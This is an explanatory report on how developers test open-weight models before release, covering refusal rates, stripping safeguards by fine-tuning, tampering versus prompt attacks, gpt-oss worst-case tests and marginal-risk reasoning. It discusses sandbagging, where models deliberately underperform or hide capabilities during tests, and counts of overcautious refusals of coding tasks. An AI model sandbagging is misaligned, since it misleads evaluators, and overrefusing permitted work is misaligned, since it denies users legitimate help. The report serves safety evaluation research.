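The verdicts depend on the cut-off. At 80%, all four models count as acceptable, and GPT-4o's weak refusals become a warning about its successors. Bowen and colleagues chose both cut-offs for illustration and don't treat the scores as definitive. They had no access to versions without mitigations, so they estimated capability with multiple-choice questions that the ordinary versions would answer. This gives a lower limit on what the models knew, but little evidence about whether they could guide someone through laboratory work. Still, the example is a fairly strong argument for publishing both results, because the refusal rates alone could not have distinguished o1 from the two models that might be safe to publish.

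The proposal could help attackers. A company that publishes its model's raw score on weapons-related tasks tells criminals whether the model is worth stealing or stripping, and detailed test methods could also be useful to them. Bowen and colleagues accept that security may rule out full disclosure. They propose that companies say publicly whether a model crossed a stated threshold and give the full methods and results in confidence to government bodies such as the AI safety institutes, which would write public summaries.

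Reporting only that a model scored "below the threshold" seems reasonable for closed models, but it doesn't tell the reader how far below, which matters if attackers' methods are likely to improve. The case for withholding the score is weaker for open-weight models, because anyone with the means can strip a published model and run the same tests. Secrecy then mostly disadvantages customers and regulators who can't run the tests themselves. Keeping a bad result confidential makes sense before release, while the developer can still decide not to publish the weights.

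Making a helpful-only version creates a security risk, since someone might steal it. Bowen and colleagues answer that companies can restrict access to it, and the added risk is small for a model whose weights will soon be public. Others might object that a safety case needs only one convincing argument, so there is no reason to measure refusals in a model that lacks a dangerous capability. Bowen and colleagues reply that those refusals show whether the developer's methods work before a more dangerous model has to rely on them. This is a good reason to measure refusals, but the capability result matters more to someone deciding whether to publish weights, because a poor refusal rate is tolerable if the model can't do much harm, and even an excellent one can't make up for a dangerous capability that anyone can unlock.

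### What refusal rates are good for

A refusal rate is a useful measure of a model's default behaviour, as long as the test requests resemble those its users will make. A company building a homework helper would learn more from a few hundred requests typical of teenagers than from a large test about nerve agents.

Refusal rates are also good for comparing versions, as long as the tester keeps everything else the same. *K2-Horizon* tests the new models, their predecessor K2-V2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the same requests, with GPT-5.6 Terra grading all the responses. If that grader is too strict, it is probably too strict with all of them, so the differences between the rates will be more trustworthy than the rates themselves. A customer who fine-tunes a model can make the same kind of comparison by running one set of requests before and after. The most informative results are the requests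 that the original refused and the new version answered.

Finally, testers can count how often a model refuses requests it should answer. A model that refused everything would have a perfect refusal rate on harmful requests but be useless. This is why the K2-Horizon agent tests include harmless tasks, and why *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification* includes a separate grading rule for safe requests.

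Excessive refusal can hinder people doing legitimate work. Moonshot AI counted how often its competitors' safeguards interrupted an in-house test of 80 coding tasks, some of which involved security. Claude Fable 5 refused one task and switched to a fallback on 13, GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguard stopped 10, and GPT-5.5 refused 3. Moonshot has an interest in making its rivals look overcautious, and outsiders can't check whether a careful model should have declined some of those tasks. It also gave no corresponding count for Kimi K3.

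## Testing what the model can do with its safeguards removed

Anyone deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs to know what others could do with the model after removing its refusals. The obvious way to find out is to remove the refusals before publishing and test the resulting model.

### Why testers should assume removal

The argument for testing a stripped model has three premises about the attacker the developer is worried about:

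1. The attacker can get at the weights.
2. Removing the safeguards costs less than the attacker is willing to spend.
3. The stripped model keeps most of its dangerous capability.

If all three are true, the attacker will use the stripped version, so the risk from that attacker is the risk posed by the stripped version. The argument only establishes which version to test, since the stripped model may lack the knowledge or skill to do much harm.

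Open-weight models generally meet the first two premises. Whether the dangerous capability survives is a question for experiments, and so far it usually has.

The argument fails if any premise is false. If a company keeps its weights on well-guarded servers and offers no fine-tuning, a lone criminal faces the refusals and filters, so the product should be tested with both in place. A foreign intelligence service might be able to steal the same weights, so claims about that attacker should be tested on the stripped model. If the company offers a fine-tuning API, customers may be able to train away the refusals but not the filters, so the tester should remove only the refusals. The argument would also fail if removal cost millions of dollars or ruined the model.

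OpenAI accepts this reasoning for open weights. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that testing should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model".

### Measuring the safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, call the difference that removal makes the safety gap. Ideally, a tester would ask the model realistic questions about weapons and have experts check the answers. Dombrowski and colleagues know of no such test, and publishing one could itself help attackers. They therefore measure two things separately and multiply them:

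E = A × C

A is the model's accuracy on a proxy test made up of harmless questions about related knowledge. C is its compliance rate, the share of openly dangerous requests it goes along with. E estimates how much dangerous capability someone can use, and the safety gap is E after safeguard removal minus E before.

Suppose a model answers 70% of the proxy questions correctly and complies with 5% of dangerous requests. Its usable capability is 70% × 5% = 3.5%. Removing the safeguards lowers its accuracy slightly, to 68%, and raises its compliance to 95%, so its usable capability becomes 68% × 95% = 64.6%. The safety gap is the difference, 61.1 percentage points. At least by this measure, the model is now about 18 times as useful to an attacker.

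E is better for comparing models than for estimating how many dangerous requests a model would answer well. Multiplying A by C assumes that the model is as good at dangerous questions as at the harmless ones in the proxy test. If it is worse at the dangerous ones, E will be too high. The proxy test is also multiple choice with four options, so a model that knew nothing would score 25% by guessing, and if it complied with 95% of requests, its E would be about 24%.

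The toolkit is free software that removes an open-weight model's safeguards and tests the model before and after. It measures accuracy on WMDP, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It checks which of the four answers the model assigns the highest probability, so refusing can't lower the model's score. To measure compliance, it uses 1,111 dangerous requests written by a language model, and another language model grades the responses. It also includes 100 trivia questions to check whether removing the safeguards has damaged the model's ordinary answers.

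Dombrowski and colleagues tried this on two 2024 model families, Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5. The smallest model had 0.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and the largest had 405 billion. The table shows the biology results after fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples, the only deliberate removal method they applied to every size. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and compliance figures, with the gap calculated before rounding.

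| Model | Accuracy, before → after | Compliance, before → after | Usable capability, before → after | Safety gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 57% → 57% | 2% → 58% | 1% → 33% | 32 |
| Llama 3B | 66% → 67% | 3% → 70% | 2% → 47% | 45 |
| Llama 8B | 73% → 73% | 0% → 73% | 0% → 53% | 53 |
| Llama 70B (version 3.3) | 82% → 82% | 18% → 78% | 15% → 64% | 49 |
| Llama 405B | 85% → 85% | 3% → 80% | 3% → 68% | 65 |
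| Qwen 0.5B | 51% → 45% | 74% → 51% | 38% → 23% | −15 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 67% → 67% | 75% → 79% | 50% → 53% | 3 |
| Qwen 7B | 75% → 75% | 43% → 98% | 32% → 74% | 41 |
| Qwen 32B | 81% → 82% | 20% → 95% | 16% → 78% | 62 |
| Qwen 72B | 84% → 84% | 21% → 92% | 18% → 77% | 60 |

Accuracy barely moved in nine of the ten models, in line with what Bowen and colleagues had found for chemistry.

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens as models get larger. This is broadly true, though not at every step up in size, and the reasons differ between the two model families. Nearly all the Llama models refused well before their safeguards were removed, so the gap grew mostly because the larger ones knew more and complied more readily afterward. The smallest Qwen models complied with about three-quarters of the dangerous biology requests even with their safeguards intact. Larger Qwen models refused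 more at the start, which explains part of the growth in Qwen's gap.

A small gap between what a model does with and without its safeguards can be a bad sign. A model with no safety training would have a gap near zero, however dangerous it was. The gap measures how much the safeguards were holding back, so someone deciding whether to publish the weights should look mainly at the model's usable capability once the safeguards are removed.

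The result also depends on how the tester removes the refusals. A second method, which alters the weights without further training, raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's compliance to 98%, compared with 73% for fine-tuning. The model's usable capability was 73% after this method and 53% after fine-tuning. The second method also did less damage to the model's trivia score, which fell from 93% to 92%, compared with a fall to 70% after fine-tuning. A tester who had tried only fine-tuning would have considerably underestimated how useful the stripped model was.

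Fine-tuning also removed safeguards by accident here, as Qi and colleagues had seen in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training the same Llama model on 50 examples with only safe answers, many of them refusals of harmful requests, raised its compliance with dangerous biology requests from 0% to 74%. A company that publishes its own fine-tuned version of a model may therefore have removed the model's safeguards without knowing it.

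Dombrowski and colleagues caution that they studied only two model families, neither with safeguards designed to resist removal. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a newer framework that covers more kinds of tampering and defence. Like their study, it measures both harmfulness and general ability after tampering.

### What testers miss if they only use prompts

Looking for jailbreaks may take a tester less effort than changing the model's weights, but the worst behaviour found this way is only a lower limit on the worst the model can do, because nobody can try every prompt.

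*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) measured how much testing with prompts alone can miss. The researchers used 65 versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had been trained to lose hazardous biology knowledge. They tried to restore that knowledge with five attacks that used only prompts and six that changed the model's weights or its internal calculations.

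One version of the model had seemed the most successful at losing hazardous knowledge while keeping its general ability. Its score on the biology part of WMDP had fallen from 70% to 26%, about what guessing would give. The best prompt attack raised the score only to 28%, but the best modification of the model raised it to 66%. A tester who used only prompts would reasonably have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

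In 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute contributed another prompt attack, which most of the researchers had no access to, as a stand-in for attacks nobody has thought of yet. Fine-tuning matched or beat it in 60 cases. Fine-tuning is therefore useful for testing closed models too, because a developer that can't extract dangerous knowledge this way has some reason to think that future jailbreaks will also fail.

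Modifying a model is not always a stronger attack than prompting it. On the original Llama model, before any attempt to remove its knowledge, the best prompt attack scored 75% and the best modification 71%. Che and colleagues recommend using both kinds of attack. All their models derive from a single small one, so the pattern may differ for other models. They repeated the experiment with nine models that other people had fine-tuned, eight of them to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to do better than prompts, but nine models were too few to establish whether success with one kind of attack predicts success with the other.

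### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Removing a model's refusals only gives an attacker access to abilities the model already has, but a well-funded attacker could also train it to do more. OpenAI tested both kinds of attack before it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with about 117 billion parameters, on 5 August 2025.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, played the part of an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, access to specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. They assumed that this attacker could do a great deal of further training but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. (An attacker who could would have little need for gpt-oss.)

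The researchers modified the model in two ways, both using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for producing the desired kind of answer. To disable refusals, they rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its ability on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a difficult science exam. To add skill, they trained it further in biology and hacking, using specialist data and tools such as a web browser. Almost anyone can disable refusals. Adding skill takes more money and expertise, although people can also do it unintentionally, for instance by training a model to be better at ordinary biology.

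OpenAI wanted to know whether either change would bring the model to "High" capability, a threshold in the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches this threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI mainly compared the model with o3, its closed model, which it had judged to be below the threshold. For biology, Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version of o3. The table compares gpt-oss, after training for biology, with human experts, o3 and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

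| Biology test | Experts' score | gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on know-how, multiple choice | 80% | Below | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | 54% | Below | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
| Long written answers on creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
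| Finding errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | Below | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

On the test with long written answers, the version OpenAI was about to release scored 0.0 because it refused to answer. After modification, the same model outscored the experts. Someone who saw only the first score might have concluded that the model could not answer the questions.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the modified model performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek with a browser.

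The comparison with other open-weight models isn't quite even. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss extra training and a browser, but tested the other three without extra training and used jailbreaks to get past their refusals. They acknowledge that this understates the other models' worst-case capabilities. The bias makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to the others, so it doesn't favor OpenAI's decision to publish the model.

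Extra training helped much less with hacking. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text. Its score on a separate set of professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed 3 points below o3's. OpenAI also tested whether the models could carry out an attack from start to finish on five simulated networks. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded on any of them unaided, although OpenAI rated four of the five as easy.

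The original gpt-oss never refused in the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser didn't help much either. The model chose not to use it 74% of the time and found something useful with it only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, mishandling tools or giving up on a promising approach too soon. Further training in hacking was unlikely to fix those, because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively to carry out long tasks.

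An attacker could compensate for a weak model by trying repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues estimated how far this would go by fitting a curve to the model's results:

success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt and α allows for attempts that resemble each other. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. From the fitted curve, the paper estimates that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. If α were 0.5, those attempts would be worth only about 19 independent ones, since the square root of 367 is roughly 19. The paper calls the 367 estimate naive, and it is an extrapolation, but it helps separate two kinds of attacker. Someone searching downloaded software for flaws can fail 366 times unnoticed, whereas someone breaking into a live network probably can't.

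OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity even after this training, and the results contributed to the decision to publish. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons a real attacker might do better. They used fairly simple tools, and their training data were small and patchy, with many cryptography puzzles but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. An attacker could give the model more pre-training, including on dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for the real tasks, and some had margins of error several points wide.

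METR (2025) reviewed the method before release and made 17 recommendations, nine of which OpenAI says it adopted. Some clearly improved the study. For example, METR asked OpenAI to separate failures due to refusal from those due to lack of ability, and to train the model on data closer to the lab-protocol test on which it was weakest.

METR asked OpenAI to publish what score would count as High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders can therefore check that gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but not how close either model was to the High threshold. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. METR removed one reference to an earlier draft of the study at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions did not change.

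The method is still a good example for other developers, but the capability findings date from mid-2025. In 2026, the open-weight Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack, the kind of task on which every model in OpenAI's study had scored zero. Wallace and colleagues had warned that even small open-weight models might reach High capability if progress continued at a similar pace. The gpt-oss results are therefore out of date as evidence about open-weight models in general.

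### Turning the results into an inability argument

A low score after safeguards are removed is the main evidence for an inability argument, meaning an argument that the model couldn't cause the harm even without them. *Safety case template for frontier AI* sets out three steps a developer could follow to build such an argument about cyberattacks.

The developer first describes specific ways the model could cause harm, naming an attacker, a method and a target for each. In the template's example, a technically minded person with no hacking expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer should cover at least the easiest scenarios, since a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

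The developer next chooses proxy tasks, such as capture-the-flag challenges, and a score that would be worrying. In the example, that score would put the non-expert on a level with a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer has to show that the tasks resemble real attacks, and should ideally measure how well non-experts and apprentices do on them without the model.

The developer then runs the tests and argues that they brought out everything the model could do. At each step, the developer has to answer "defeaters", which are reasons the argument might be wrong.

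The gpt-oss results fit this structure fairly well. Wallace and colleagues point out that a bad score in a simulated network strongly suggests that a model lacks skills it would need for real attacks, though a good score wouldn't prove that it could carry them out. Failing every easy scenario after expensive training is therefore decent evidence of inability. The human comparison is the weakest part. OpenAI had measured experts' performance on its biology tests, but for hacking it had no human baseline and only expected that a professional could solve all the simulated networks and most of the challenges. The results therefore don't establish how much the model would improve a non-expert's ability, which is what the example claim is about.

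The template also has a part that developers of open-weight models can't fully use. It divides cyberattacks into familiar kinds, which developers can test for, and kinds that nobody has foreseen. For the unforeseen kinds, the developer promises to watch how people use the model, revise the safety case if something unexpected happens and take the model offline in an emergency. A developer that has published the weights can do little more than watch for new attacks in the world at large. Under the template, developers should therefore try to foresee more before an open release, which in practice means lowering the score that counts as worrying to leave room for surprises.

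### How an inability argument can go wrong

A model can look safer than it is if testers do too little elicitation, which is the effort to draw out everything the model can do. The template recommends that testers keep improving their prompts, tools and fine-tuning until the gains tail off. The comparison between the two removal methods on Llama shows how much this can matter, since switching methods added about 20 points to the model's usable capability. Some attackers will also have resources that the testers lack. A government, for example, might train the model on a private collection of software flaws. Even a diligent developer can't rule that out, so the template again suggests a cautious threshold.

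Proxy tests can be unrepresentative, because a model may do badly on puzzles but well in a real attack, or the reverse. Skills can also combine in ways that separate scores don't capture. A company that wants to release its model has an incentive to choose tasks the model fails. Outside reviewers can help, but only if they can challenge the choice of tasks and the threshold. METR asked OpenAI why it had included the lab-protocol test and received an answer, but did not receive the criteria for High capability.

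**Models that underperform on purpose.** A model might recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, the template judged current models very unlikely to be capable of this. That judgement now looks outdated, because CSIS has since described advanced models that hid their capabilities in simulated scenarios. Fine-tuning a model on successful solutions partly helps, because it makes deliberate underperformance harder to sustain, but it can fail if the examples suit the model badly or don't carry over to new tasks. Stripping refusals addresses a simpler problem, in which a tester mistakes a refusal for a lack of ability.

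A model's weights don't change after publication, but people keep finding better ways to use them. OpenAI describes its hacking results as probable lower limits, since better tools or elicitation could raise them substantially. Suppose a stripped model scores 30% on a set of hacking tasks, the worrying score is 50%, and better tools add 8 points a year. The argument that the model is too weak to be dangerous then stops holding after two and a half years. A developer can withdraw a hosted model at that point but can't recall published weights, so for those the argument has to cover, at release, the whole period in which people are likely to use the model.

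### Whether worst-case tests exaggerate the danger

A fair objection to these tests is that few criminals have the expertise of OpenAI's researchers. Wallace and colleagues used the company's own training methods, and they say some of their datasets probably took more expertise to assemble than a novice would have. The tests also leave out problems that real attackers face, such as obtaining materials, working safely in a laboratory and avoiding the police. A model that looks dangerous after a million dollars' worth of training might therefore be of little use to the people most likely to misuse it.

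Che and colleagues answer with a principle from safety engineering. Engineers design buildings to bear several times the load they expect, because they can't predict the worst load exactly and the consequences of being wrong are serious. The same reasoning applies to a model that its developer can't recall.

Open weights also allow one person to modify a model and another to misuse it. A skilled group can do the expensive work and publish the result. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains gpt-oss for legitimate research and then releases the weights. OpenAI's worst-case study excluded this scenario, so in that respect it did not test the worst case.

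Both replies are good reasons to run the tests, but a bad result still isn't conclusive. If a well-funded effort can't get a model to do anything dangerous, weaker attackers will probably fail too. If it can, the developer learns only that some attackers could succeed, and needs further tests to find out which. Reporting the two kinds of modification separately, as OpenAI did, makes this easier. The results with refusals disabled apply to almost anyone who can download the model, while those with added skill apply to well-funded groups and anyone they share their version with. If a model becomes dangerous only after expensive training, its developer could still argue that a lone criminal would be unable to get dangerous help from it, but only until somebody publishes the trained version.

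## Judging the remaining risk against what is already available

After testing a model with its safeguards removed, a developer still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It can judge the absolute risk, which is the harm people could do with the model, or the marginal risk, which is the harm the model adds to what existing models and tools already make possible.

Suppose 100 novices attempt a dangerous task. With only search engines and textbooks, 10 succeed, compared with 30 using the best model anyone can already download and 31 using a new model whose refusals someone has removed. The new model is alarming by the absolute standard, because nearly a third of novices succeed with its help, but it hardly matters by the marginal standard, because it adds one success over the downloadable model.

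The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines marginal risk as a counterfactual, the difference between a world with the model and one without it. Let S be everything already available, and H(S) the harm to expect from it. The marginal risk of a new model m is then

H(S ∪ {m}) − H(S).

The answer depends on S as much as on m. The same model can be dangerous to publish in January and pass in June because S has changed.

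### The case for the marginal standard

If the developer in the example keeps its model private, 30 novices succeed instead of 31, and everyone who wanted the model for research or to run on private data goes without it. Restricting one model achieves little when an equally capable one is already public and will stay public. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likewise argues that paying attention to marginal risk keeps interventions in proportion to the risk.

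Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, turn this into a sliding scale. They work at Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. They would require the most intensive testing and an outside audit for an open-weight model that exceeds the best closed models, standard tests for one that equals them, and lighter measures for one well below them. According to CSIS, official American guidance takes a similar approach. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models partly for this reason.

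The argument is weaker when an equally capable model is expected but not yet available. Suppose two companies each plan to publish a model, and either one alone would raise the number of successful novices from 10 to 30. If each company assumes that the other will publish, each can truthfully call its own marginal risk zero, even though together they add 20 successes. Either company could also be wrong about the other's plans, and even a delay of a few months might be worthwhile.

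To count as equal, the existing model must match the new one's test scores and also be about as easy to obtain, run and strip of safety training. Otherwise, the new model will give more people the same ability.

### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Thinking Machines, an American company led by Mira Murati, published the weights of its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026. Two weeks later, it explained the decision in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). Because Inkling was not among the most capable models, the company said, the main issue was whether publishing it would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

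The company used three kinds of test:

- *Internal tests* covered what Inkling knew about weapons and hacking and whether it could put that knowledge to use. They also covered direct requests for harmful content, and harmful prompts paired with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages. The results were in line with those of other open-weight models.
- *Four outside organisations* had early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage.
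- *A fine-tuning study* tried to bring out the model's worst-case capabilities. The company concluded from it that refusals were not a durable safeguard.

Thinking Machines concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. Inkling's general abilities make this plausible. In the *Inkling Model Card* (2026), GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model that anyone could already download, did better on all ten reasoning and agent tests with a score for both models. But the card has no scores from the weapons or hacking tests. It also doesn't state how large an increase in risk would have counted as material, so readers have to take that part of the conclusion largely on trust.

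Thinking Machines says that finding a model doesn't advance the frontier of dangerous capability is "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling could make existing dangerous abilities easier to use because it handles images and audio, is easy to customise or is accessible.

Inkling-Small, which the company published on 30 July, shows why accessibility matters. It scored 80.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, while the larger Inkling scored 77.6%. Its compressed version runs on a single high-end processor, whereas Inkling's needs at least four. If both models had the same harmful skill, comparing their scores would show no added risk from the smaller one, even though more people could afford to run it. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) nonetheless reaches the same conclusion as Inkling's card, that the model adds no material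 risk to what open-weight models already pose.

These conclusions are more judgement than measurement. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* lists estimating worst-case and marginal risk among the open problems the company wants researchers to work on. Tse and colleagues think most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what already exists.

### How far behind the frontier Kimi K3 was

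On 23 July 2026, the British and American government institutes jointly published *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026), which found Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 "significantly below" the leading models at hacking. Moonshot had launched the model as a hosted service a week earlier and planned to publish the weights by 27 July.

They used two tests. ExploitBench contains 41 recent security flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far a model gets towards turning each flaw into a working attack. The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table gives the results. The American average on ExploitBench comes from *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

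| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws it used to run code of its choice on the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

The institutes switched off safeguards only for the American models, but refusals probably had little effect on Kimi K3's scores either. They tested it through its hosted service, whose safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. But the assessment doesn't describe any extra training in hacking like the training OpenAI gave gpt-oss, so the results are a lower limit on what a well-funded group could get from the weights. The hosting arrangements also restricted which tests the institutes could run, and their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking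 ability is based only on ExploitBench.

The American models without their safeguards are a poor baseline for marginal risk, because most criminals can't get them in that form. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that a provider can quickly roll back a closed model or cut off access to it. A better baseline would combine the safeguarded closed models that customers get with the open-weight models already available.

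The assessment also compares Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model at hacking as of June. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 of the network attack on average. Kimi K3 was thus well behind the frontier but better at hacking than the best model a criminal could previously have downloaded, and its release added to the hacking capability available in open weights.

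A model behind the frontier can also be dangerous in absolute terms. The institutes concluded from Kimi K3's one complete attack that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself, if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model paid no penalty for setting off alarms. One success in ten is also a rough estimate, consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. But an attacker can try many targets. With a 10% chance at each of 22 similar networks, the chance of at least one complete attack would be

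1 − 0.9²² ≈ 90%.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a full run of this test costs about $46 with GLM-5.2. At that price, 22 attempts would cost about $1,000.

The gap is easier to interpret as a length of time. AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well at hacking as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months before them, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Whether an open model behind the frontier is safe therefore depends on how dangerous the closed models it matches are. Closed models made some of their largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, and AISI did not assume that open models would repeat them on the same schedule.

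Three weeks after the Kimi K3 assessment, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios reported that, among the models Z.ai tested on ExploitBench, only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GLM-5.3. Z.ai ran those tests itself, but the results suggest that anyone using the July gap to judge open-weight models in general would have needed a new comparison by mid-August.

### How small increases add up

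Suppose that each new model lets two more novices succeed than the last, and that every developer treats an increase of less than three as immaterial. Ten releases could then produce the 30 successful novices in the earlier example without any developer failing a marginal test. That total would be intolerable to a government that set its limit at 25.

| Release | Novices who succeed | Increase over the last model | Marginal test | Absolute threshold of 25 |
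|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any release | 10 | – | – | Below |
| First | 12 | 2 | Passes | Below |
| Fourth | 18 | 2 | Passes | Below |
| Seventh | 24 | 2 | Passes | Below |
| Eighth | 26 | 2 | Passes | Above |
| Tenth | 30 | 2 | Passes | Above |

The eighth release crosses the threshold, but its developer has done nothing that wasn't done in the first seven. A single model that raised the number from 10 to 30 would have failed the marginal test.

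The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* calls this the "boiling frog" problem. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* calls it a slippery slope and warns that risk could grow exponentially. That would happen if developers allowed a fixed percentage increase with each release. At 10%, 10 successes would become about 26 after ten releases, and each increase would be larger than the last.

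The steps would be even harder to notice in real tests. If researchers tested each new model and the one before it with 100 novices per model, the margin of error on the difference would range from about 9 novices for the first release to about 13 for the tenth, far larger than an increase of two. Every developer could honestly report no significant difference from the previous model, even though the difference between the first and last models would be obvious.

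Released models can also help developers build later models. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines used data from existing open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of training its model Inkling. A test of marginal risk on the day of release doesn't measure what a model contributes to later ones.

### Fixed baselines and absolute ceilings

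One remedy is to compare every model with the same baseline, such as what people can do without AI or what they can do with the models that were public on a given date. In the example, a rule that allowed at most 15 successes above the original 10 would have stopped the eighth release. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* favours studies that compare people using AI with people working without it, and rejects basing the decision to release an open-weight model on a comparison with the developer's previous open-weight release.

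A fixed baseline goes out of date. If somebody publishes the eighth model anyway, the rule will block every later model of equal ability, even though blocking them no longer keeps that ability from anyone. The rule then loses the main advantage of the marginal standard. Someone also has to choose the baseline date, and a developer would prefer a recent one.

The other remedy is an absolute ceiling, a level of total risk that no release may exceed, even if it adds little to the risk that already exists. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) takes this approach, proposing several tiers of access with full openness only for models that developers have shown to be safe enough. But someone must then decide how much harm is tolerable and which test scores correspond to that level. Nobody can match scores to harm precisely while most tests are harmless stand-ins for the real task.

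Tse and colleagues would let the ceiling depend on how well society can withstand the harm. Better security software or checks on orders for synthetic DNA could make a given capability tolerable where it wasn't before. This is sensible, but published weights reach every country at once, including the least prepared. Developers could also raise a movable ceiling to fit whichever model they want to publish next. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that small increases compound across releases, and recommend that developers periodically review whether the ceiling should change.

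A ceiling is most useful just before anyone crosses it. In the example, the eighth model is the first to reach an intolerable level of capability, and its developer could still keep that capability from the public, but a comparison with the seventh model would give it no reason to. Once such a model is public, withholding a similar one does much less good, and the marginal standard becomes the better guide to whether to release it. The total risk still matters to governments and companies because it determines how much they need to spend on defence.

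### Whether open models help defenders more

Publishing a model could also reduce total harm, which would make its marginal risk negative. Tse and colleagues point out that defenders can inspect open-weight models, adapt them and run them on their own machines, so defenders depend less on a few closed providers. A hospital that can't send details of its network to an outside company could still use such a model to search for weaknesses.

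There is some evidence that these models are useful for defence. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it also launched a public record of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Z.ai had not yet published the model's weights, so the record is better evidence that defenders benefit from a capable model than that they need the weights to be public.

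After a flaw is found, somebody still has to write a patch and every affected organisation has to install it, while an attacker needs only one organisation that hasn't. AISI put the cost of a full network-attack run at about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against roughly $85 with the closed Claude models it compared, and the lower price is available to criminals as well as hospitals. Defence may be even slower in biology, because a new vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a software patch.

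Thinking Machines is uncertain about the net effect and is offering grants for research into training that improves defensive skills more than offensive ones. It warns that training might appear to favor defenders only because it suppresses offensive skills, which attackers could then recover.

### Releasing in stages

A developer can give defenders a head start by widening access in steps. It might first give access to vetted security teams, then offer a monitored service and fine-tuning on its own servers, and publish the weights only if the evidence still supports doing so. OpenAI did something similar in 2019, when it initially withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 over fears of misuse.

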